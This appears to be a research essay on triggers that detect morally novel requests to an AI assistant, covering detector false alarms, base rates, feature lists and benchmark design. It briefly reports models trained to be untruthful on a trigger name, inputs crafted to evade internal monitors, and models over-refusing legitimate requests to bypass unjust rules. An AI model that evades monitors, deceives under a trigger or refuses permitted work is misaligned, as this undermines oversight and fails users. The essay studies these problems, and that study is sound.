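T3 cannot learn trigger words in the same way, because it never trains on harmful prompts. But it also relies on a model's representation of the text, and Wang and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites had similar representations. T3 uses different models, so that finding may not apply to it. Testing T3 on the bread recipe and the other rewrites would show how much of its 0.96 score on AdvBench depends on the prompts being harmful.

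The same language models did much better when asked whether a prompt was safe, classifying at least 96.5% of prompts correctly in every collection tried. This supports the idea of following a quick alarm with slower judgement, although the comparison included only the original prompts and not the harmless rewrites.

### Harm without moral novelty

Even a perfect detector of harmful prompts would be poor at detecting moral novelty. Most prompts in these benchmarks ask for help with things that accepted guidance already forbids, such as making a bomb, so a model can refuse them without deliberating. But the message about Mrs K.'s consent resembles typical safe usage in every respect that T3 measures.

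Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a slower method that reasons about the user's intent. T3 would screen out clear outliers, and the slower method would examine prompts near the boundary between typical and atypical. Unlike the trigger discussed so far, this combination might give the most unusual prompts no deliberation. That may be sensible for a string of random-looking characters, but a request like that of the widower who wants confirmations of his late wife's visits would deserve deliberation.

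Novelty scores can still improve a detector designed for a particular kind of problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This raised the monitor's average detection rate for misaligned behaviour by seven percentage points.

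### Harmless people who write unusually

A detector may raise more false alarms in real use than in a published test. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used prompts from Dolly, which people wrote as training examples, to choose thresholds that should have flagged 5% of harmless prompts. When they applied these thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users, a perplexity detector flagged between 12% and 17% of the harmless ones. Other types of detector had similar problems, and some flagged more than a quarter.

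Setting the threshold using real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the perplexity detector then caught only 12% to 25% of attacks on average, compared with 23% to 36% before. T3's reference data also include Dolly, so the agency should check any such detector on its own clients' messages.

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. T3 had one of its best results, an AUROC of 0.99, on a collection of tweets that Davidson and colleagues gathered in 2017. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that tweets in African American English in that collection were more likely to be labelled "offensive". Classifiers trained on such data labelled tweets by African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. A detector that flagged tweets simply because their dialect was unusual would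 also appear to do well on this collection, since some of its mistakes would match mistakes in the labels.

Second-language writing may have the opposite effect on some detectors. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested programs for detecting machine-written text, many of which look for low perplexity. The programs wrongly labeled more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, apparently because a limited vocabulary made the essays predictable. A novelty detector based on likelihood might therefore rate such writing as especially ordinary. But a client who uses unusual spelling or mixes two languages could still get a high novelty score, so the agency can't assume that the scores will always be wrong in the same direction.

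Suppose that all the agency's clients write equally often, that 5% of them write in a way the detector scores as unusual, and that it flags 30% of their messages but only 3.7% of everyone else's. The overall false-alarm rate would be the intended 5%, but this small group would receive 30% of the false alarms. If slow reasoning delays an answer or makes the assistant ask more questions, these clients would get worse service because of how they write. Adding more of their messages to the reference data would help, as OR-Bench's safe prompts probably helped T3.

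Fiction causes false alarms when its subject matter sounds dangerous. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, which some models refuse because they associate it with real crime. According to the paper, attack detectors often make the same mistake. A novelty detector could instead flag the question because nobody had mentioned wizards to the agency before.

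Thought experiments are a less obvious case. A student who asks for a summary of the footbridge dilemma only needs an accurate one, so an alarm would be false. If the student asks whether pushing the man would be right, that is a moral question with no accepted answer, and it may deserve slow reasoning even though nobody is in danger. Both requests would be equally unusual for a scheduling assistant, so a novelty score would give little reason to treat them differently.

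### A thousand cases in a million

False alarms far outnumbered correct ones in the earlier example of odd messages, and the same can happen with morally new requests. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are morally new, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other requests that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{new}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

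Suppose one request in a thousand is morally new, and the detector catches 80% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That performance is slightly better than T3's apparent result on OR-Bench, where the task was to detect harm. Among a million requests, 1,000 are morally new, and the detector catches 800 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950. Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms, or about 1.6%, are correct.

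Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If slow reasoning takes ten times as much computation as a quick answer, using it on the 50,750 flagged requests increases total computation by about half, compared with tenfold if it is used on every request. Deliberation is worthwhile on average if the benefit in a morally new case outweighs the computation needed for about 63 deliberations. But if a person had to spend two minutes on each alarm, the agency would need almost 1,700 hours to find the 800 cases, and it would still miss 200.

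The result changes with the detector's error rates:

| Morally new requests caught | Other requests flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 15% | 800 | 149,850 | 0.5% |
| 8% | 5% | 80 | 49,950 | 0.16% |

The third row uses a false-alarm rate similar to the one Tehabsim and colleagues measured for perplexity on real users' prompts. Even at a 1% rate, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch 80% of the morally new requests while flagging fewer than one in 1,200 of the others.

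The 80% is an assumption, because none of these benchmarks labels requests as morally new. The last row uses the alarm rate from the earlier calculation, in which the software agent's consent changed one feature out of 768. At that rate, 0.16% of flagged requests would be morally new, compared with 0.1% if the agency chose requests for slow reasoning at random.

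## Triggers that measure novelty in moral features

A detector that scores a whole message treats a change in who gives consent as one small difference among hundreds. A designer could instead measure novelty only in the facts that count for or against an action. Several methods do this or something close to it, but each needs a reliable way to find those facts.

### Describing a case by its moral features

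In the most direct method, a program such as a language model turns each message into a short list of morally relevant features. The detector then compares only this list, not the wording, with the lists for settled cases.

Suppose the home-care agency records four features: who consents, whether the client depends on the visit, whether anyone else depends on it, and whether the assistant can undo the action. The distance between two cases $m$ and $m'$ is the number of features on which they differ,

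$$d(m,m') = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}[m_j \neq m'_j],$$

and the novelty score is the distance to the closest settled case. The request in Elizabethan verse has the same features as hundreds of ordinary requests to move a visit, so it scores 0. The cancellation from Mrs K.'s software agent has the value "a program" for the first feature. No settled case has that value, so it scores at least 1.

Machine ethics programs already describe situations by their moral features. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen et al., 2018) describes GenEth, which helps ethicists work through dilemmas in a particular field. GenEth uses whole numbers to record factors such as harm and benefit, and how far each possible action satisfies or violates the related duties. It then infers general principles from comparisons between pairs of actions. A designer could turn GenEth into a trigger by calling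 the slow process whenever its principles rank neither action above the other.

Combinations of features are harder to handle. Twenty yes-or-no features have $2^{20}$ combinations, just over a million. An archive of 5,000 settled cases could cover at most 0.5% of them, so a detector that flagged every new combination would raise many false alarms, as we would expect from Dale's objection to Greene. The designer could instead check only pairs of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 760. Checking pairs would catch the case of the client who refuses visits that her frail brother depends on, provided the program detects the brother, but it would miss a conflict that arises only when three features occur together.

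The list must also contain the right features. If it records only whether someone consented, the software agent's message looks settled. A language model could instead write an open-ended list for each case, but a detector that compared these lists by their embeddings could again confuse "the client consented" with "the client did not consent".

Programs that identify moral features make more mistakes on unfamiliar text. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well language models detect moral content in a collection of online comments. BERT, a small model from 2018, missed 22% of the moral comments when it had trained on similar data and 31% when it had not, while its false-alarm rate rose from 23% to 25%. For comments about authority, its miss rate rose from 14% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 7% of the moral comments, but it also found moral content in 63% of the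 comments that had none.

### Settled cases and the differences that matter

A trigger can also retrieve the settled case most like the new one, list the differences, and check whether any would change the verdict. This formalizes how courts distinguish precedents.

According to Yu and colleagues, MoralDM, a program from 2008, made decisions by combining established moral rules, including some that forbid an act whatever its consequences, with analogies to cases that people had already resolved. Comparing each new case with every old one would take too long as the archive grew, so a 2015 extension used structure mapping, which looks for corresponding parts in two cases. For example, a daughter who cancels her mother's visit corresponds to a program that cancels Mrs K.'s, because each claims to speak for a client about her care, even if their messages share few words.

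Two older programs by Bruce McLaren are closer to a trigger because they leave the verdict to a person. Truth-Teller compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists which reasons they share and which distinguish them. SIROCCO retrieves past cases and passages of professional codes that are relevant to a new engineering ethics problem.

For the message about Mrs K., the agency's trigger might retrieve a case in which a daughter with legal authority cancelled an ironing visit. The new case differs in the day, the client's name and the sender, which is a program. Accepted guidance makes the day and the name irrelevant, but it doesn't establish whether a program can cancel a visit as the daughter did, so the trigger fires. It should also fire if two equally close precedents support opposite verdicts.

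Even with an archive that records the reasons for decisions, judging whether a difference matters requires some moral reasoning, which the trigger was supposed to limit. The method may therefore work best as a second stage, after a check that takes less computation.

A language model may also ignore the differences. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, to explain its verdicts on people who broke a rule for a special reason. In 79% of cases, its explanation quoted the rule and left out what was special about the situation. A trigger built on such a model could retrieve the right precedent and then apply it without taking the software agent into account.

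### Values that training leaves open

Instead of comparing cases, a system can check whether its training determines what it should value in a new one. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for this called inverse reward design. A reward function scores how good outcomes are, and its designers usually write it with certain situations in mind. The method treats the function as evidence of what they want in those situations, and not as an instruction for every situation:

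$$P(w\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\,P(w).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the reward function the designers wrote, $\tilde M$ is the environment they had in mind, and $w$ is one possibility for what they really want. The first factor on the right is high if a system that followed $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ would do well under $w$.

In the researchers' example, a robot with a reward function for crossing grass and dirt encounters lava. Because the training environment $\tilde M$ contained no lava, the reward function provides no evidence about how bad lava is. The robot plans for the worst of the plausible values and goes around the lava.

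A trigger could fire when plausible values imply different best actions. Suppose cancelling Mrs K.'s visit at once is worth $1+w$, where $w$ is the value of acting on a program's consent, and phoning her first is worth 0.5. If the assistant's training is equally consistent with $w=-2$, $w=0$ and $w=1$, cancelling is worth −1, 1 or 2. Cancelling is worse than phoning if $w=-2$ and better otherwise, so the trigger fires. This disagreement would be lost if the assistant only compared averages, because cancelling is worth 0.67 on average, slightly more than phoning.

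The method works only if the new thing appears as a separate feature. If the robot's sensors record lava as reddish dirt, the robot will treat it as dirt. Planning for the worst can also make a system avoid harmless new things, such as a paved road that its designers never mentioned.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, calls a related problem model splintering. It occurs when, in a new situation, the concepts a system's values depend on become ambiguous or their usual features no longer occur together. For example, when Mrs K.'s software agent claims to give consent for her, it may know her wishes but can't be held responsible for a bad decision.

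Armstrong uses the term "value extrapolation" for the task of extending values across such a split. Aligned AI published a simple benchmark for it with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every happy face has the word "happy" written on it and every sad face has the word "sad", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the word. Other pictures, without labels, include happy faces with the word "sad" and sad faces with the word "happy". A good method should find both interpretations, so that a person can choose between them.

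Value extrapolation partly answers Li and colleagues' objection that an ensemble trained on enough ordinary data will agree even about unfamiliar inputs, because it looks for models that fit the training data but disagree elsewhere. However, any set of examples can be generalised in endless ways, most of them useless. The benchmark also supplies pictures in which face and word conflict, but the agency would have no such examples when the first software agent wrote to it.

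### Familiar answers for unfamiliar reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that look ordinary but arise in an unusual way. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the non-profit Alignment Research Center proposed it in 2022. Their standard example is a camera that guards a diamond. The screen normally shows the diamond because it is there, but a thief could tamper with the camera to produce the same image. A detector that examined only the image could not distinguish the two cases. They proposed learning how a system's internal activity produces its outputs on trusted inputs, then flagging any output that has a different explanation. In practice, many experiments have applied ordinary novelty scores, such as Mahalanobis distance, to a model's internal activity.

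The results so far are mixed. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. A detector that used the models' internal activity identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. In 2025 David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tried many detectors on similar models. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none did so for every model and task. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers could design inputs that make harmful behaviour look normal to several kinds of internal monitor, including novelty detectors.

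Mechanistic anomaly detection has a more basic difficulty with moral novelty, because the assistant may cancel Mrs K.'s visit through the same internal steps as any other cancellation, leaving no anomaly to detect. Its mistake would be using its usual reasons in a case where nobody has established that they apply. The method is better suited to a system that has started to reach familiar answers for the wrong reasons, for example by approving every message that carries a staff signature.

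### Reducing the weight of a rule

An alarm can also change how much weight a system gives to its rules. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) develop this idea for systems that combine several moral theories. Each theory $t$ gives each action $a$ a score $t(a)$ and has a credence $c(t)$, a weight that reflects how many people endorse it. The system chooses the action with the highest average score, weighted by credence.

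Szabo and Modgil argue that these credences should depend on the context and on the action. They multiply each credence by factors between 0 and 1:

$$c_a(t) = \alpha\, g_1(a,t)\cdots g_m(a,t)\,c(t).$$

Each $g$ represents a feature of the context, such as a shortage of time or the novelty of the situation, and $\alpha$ rescales the credences for each action so that they add up to 1.

In the worked example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on well-being, starts with a credence of 0.6, and rule-based ethics starts with 0.4. The robot can't reliably predict in the time available how many lives the insulin would save, so when it evaluates saving the insulin, it multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1. After the two credences are rescaled to sum to 1, utilitarianism's is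 0.13.

Novelty works against rules instead, because the people who wrote them may not have foreseen the situation. Szabo and Modgil illustrate this with the ambulance in the park but don't give numbers, so the following ones are invented. Suppose rule-based ethics has a credence of 0.7 and utilitarianism has 0.3. Keeping the ambulance out scores 0 under both theories, while letting it in scores −2 under the rules and 3 under utilitarianism. Without any adjustment, letting it in has an average score of

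$$0.7\times(-2)+0.3\times 3=-0.5,$$

so the ambulance stays out. If novelty multiplies the rules' credence by 0.1, the credences become 0.19 and 0.81. The average rises to about 2.05, and the ambulance goes in.

The 0.1 has to come from outside the formula. Any factor above about 0.64 would keep the ambulance out, so the method depends on already having a good novelty signal.

An emergency also leaves little time to think. If the shortage of time multiplies utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 as well, the two factors cancel and the ambulance stays out. Szabo and Modgil's alternative formula takes the smallest of the factors and the original credence instead of multiplying them. Here it would give the theories equal weight, and the ambulance would go in with an average score of 0.5. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use either formula.

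They also prove that such adjustments can make a system choose an action that every theory ranks below the alternative, because the weights differ between actions. They don't regard this as a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern holds within every group but reverses when the groups are combined. But a false alarm could cause the same reversal, which is a reason to have the alarm start the slow process instead of changing the weights directly.

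### When several signals share a blind spot

A common objection to all these methods is that the program that identifies the morally relevant facts can fail on exactly the cases that are new. Jin and colleagues found such failures in InstructGPT's explanations, which left out 39% of the people or groups that a decision affected and gave an incomplete account of the effects for 58%. A program that overlooked the frail brother would describe his sister's message as an ordinary refusal, and no later step could correct this.

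Models newer than InstructGPT probably overlook less, but even the stable lists that Kilov and colleagues found in 2026 could be incomplete.

Defenders of these triggers can reply that, used together, several imperfect signals will miss fewer cases than any one of them. Suppose the agency uses three signals and starts the slow process if any of them fires. If each signal misses 30% of morally new cases and their errors are independent, all three will miss $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of those cases.

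The errors may not be independent, however. Suppose a share $h$ of morally new cases is invisible to every signal, perhaps because the decisive fact is not in the message. The signals make independent errors on the rest, and each still misses 30% overall. The share that all $n$ signals miss is then

$$h+(1-h)\left(\frac{0.3-h}{1-h}\right)^{n}.$$

| Cases invisible to every signal | Correlation between two signals' misses | Missed by all three | Missed by all of ten |
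|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.12 | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

A correlation of only 0.26 between the three signals' errors makes them miss four times as many cases as they would if the errors were independent. Adding more signals of the same kind barely helps, because some cases are undetectable by any signal of that kind.

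Using more signals also produces more false alarms. If each signal wrongly flags 5% of the requests that are not morally new, three independent signals together flag 14.3% of them. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is morally new. With one signal, about 1.4% of alarms are correct. With three, 0.7% are, even if every morally new request triggers at least one signal. Lowering the threshold of a single detector also catches more cases and raises more false alarms, so a fair comparison between one signal and several would hold the false-alarm rate constant.

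A feature list, a precedent search and a novelty score are likely to share many errors if they all use the same language model to read the same message. Asking the carer who visits the house draws on different information and might reveal the brother. Designers can measure the overlap in errors by testing all their signals on the same labelled cases and counting how often they miss the same ones.

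### Queues, neighbours and a swimming pool

No established benchmark labels cases by both statistical and moral novelty, but two related studies have useful designs. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line, using 25 scenarios set in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom. In one scenario, a customer needs to replace a soup spoon he dropped, and in another, a customer wants to buy a second soda. Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable and rated how it would affect the people in line. Of the 407 participants, 301 passed the attention checks.

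The answers varied by degree and didn't divide the scenarios simply into forbidden and permitted. The simple exception the researchers had considered, that people may cut in if they don't want the main service (such as buying food), didn't explain the results. People's verdicts were most closely related to ratings of what would happen if everyone in the same situation cut in.

Half of the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts, and half rated them afterwards. The order made no significant difference in any scenario. The researchers suggest that people had already considered the consequences when they judged. If so, an instruction to deliberate may add little when the fast answer already reflects the relevant facts.

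Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025), in a short account of the study with the same title, report how well several models predicted these verdicts. Their own model relates the scenario to people's evaluations of it, and those evaluations to the verdict. It matched the 78.7% accuracy of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, and trained faster. It treats the reason for cutting in as one of 25 known values, so it would have no entry for a 26th. A designer could use a missing entry as a novelty signal.

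Jin and colleagues extended this work into a benchmark, MoralExceptQA. It contains 148 short scenarios about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with someone else's property, and don't jump into a camp's swimming pool with a big splash. The researchers invented the pool rule for the study and said it was meant either to protect children's art from water or to avoid distracting the children with noise.

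Each scenario changes who benefits, who suffers, or whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose. For example, 88% of people let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar go first, but only 5% did the same for a traveller whose flight left in three hours. 70% allowed a child to jump into the pool when a bee was attacking her.

Language models had to predict whether most people would allow the exception. The table gives F1 scores, which balance missed exceptions against exceptions that a model wrongly allowed. A perfect score is 100. The last row shows the results when InstructGPT first answered questions about the rule's purpose, the benefits and the harms:

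| Method | All cases | Lines | Property | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Always "no" | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| InstructGPT, answering directly | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT, reasoning about moral features | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement from reasoning about moral features came from the scenarios about lines. The reasoning made little difference for the invented pool rule, which is the closest of the three to a new moral problem. Overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 61% for a program that always answered "no".

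Jin and colleagues also checked whether InstructGPT gave similar verdicts on similarly worded cases. The correlation between similarity of text and similarity of verdict was 0.19 across all pairs of cases, but 0.90 among cases about the bathroom line.

Later models have done better. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that Kwon and colleagues reached an F1 score of 84.3 in 2023 by combining GPT-4 with features from moral psychology. It also argues that such results look weaker when examined closely, citing Kilov and colleagues' 2025 comparison of models with people. Jin and colleagues published their cases openly in 2022, so a high score from a current model might partly reflect its training data, and a new test would need new cases.

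More recent evidence suggests that a model can recognise an exception and still not act on it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused to help in 75% of these cases, even when they discussed why the rule should not apply. This task differs from predicting people's verdicts, but the result means that a trigger could work perfectly and the model could still follow the rule.

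Most of the clear cases in these studies are not morally new by the definition used here, because people largely agree about them. Cases that divide people are the best candidates for moral novelty, but MoralExceptQA's main score reduces each result to a "yes" or a "no". The researchers also compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who said "yes". Reasoning about moral features improved the verdicts but, by one of their measures (cross-entropy), moved the probabilities further from people's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar finding about dilemmas for self-driving cars, where models' preferences were nearly deterministic and people's were more graded. Models are therefore a poor substitute for human judges when the aim is to measure disagreement.

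### A four-way test

A test of moral triggers should vary statistical and moral novelty separately. For the agency, the test could start with a settled case: "Mrs K.'s daughter, who has power of attorney, consents to the cancellation of Thursday's visit." A second version would replace "daughter, who has power of attorney" with "software agent", and two more would put both messages into Elizabethan verse. All four messages cancel the same ironing visit, so the stakes stay the same.

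Several people who know home care would then independently label each case. They should say what the assistant should do and whether accepted guidance settles it. They might all want to phone Mrs K. and still agree that no rule covers software agents.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, shows how to report agreement. Two experts independently graded whether models' answers met certain criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

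$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each call half of the cases unsettled, they will agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.75 requires agreement on 87.5%. Judging whether guidance settles a case may be harder than grading an answer, so agreement could be lower. The authors should also publish the votes for each case, because a three-to-two split is different from a unanimous verdict.

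The results should include a separate alarm rate for each combination. The earlier example with 768 features would give roughly these rates for a detector that scores the whole message:

| | Morally settled | Morally unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual wording** | 5% | 8% |
| **Unusual wording** | 78% | 83% |

A single AUROC could hide how little the detector responds to moral novelty. Suppose 90% of the unsettled cases in a benchmark have unusual wording, but only 10% of the settled ones do. The detector would raise an alarm on 75.5% of the unsettled cases and 12.3% of the settled ones. If the only score is whether the alarm fires, the AUROC is

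$$\frac{1+0.755-0.123}{2}\approx 0.82.$$

With equal numbers in all four groups, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.52.

A useful trigger would have high rates in the right-hand column and low rates in the left-hand one. The comparison should also include small edits with no moral significance, such as changing the daughter to a son with the same legal authority. Otherwise a detector could do well by reacting to any change in who is writing.

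A test would need more than 1,000 independent cases in each group, about seven times as many as MoralExceptQA contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between alarm rates of 5% and 8%. A trigger worth using should produce a much larger difference. If it flagged 50% of the unsettled cases and 5% of the settled ones, a few dozen cases in each group would be enough.

Different people should write the test cases and build the trigger. If the builders know that the test includes consent given by software, they can add "who consents" to their list of features, and the test will no longer show whether the trigger can detect a moral question its designers hadn't thought of.
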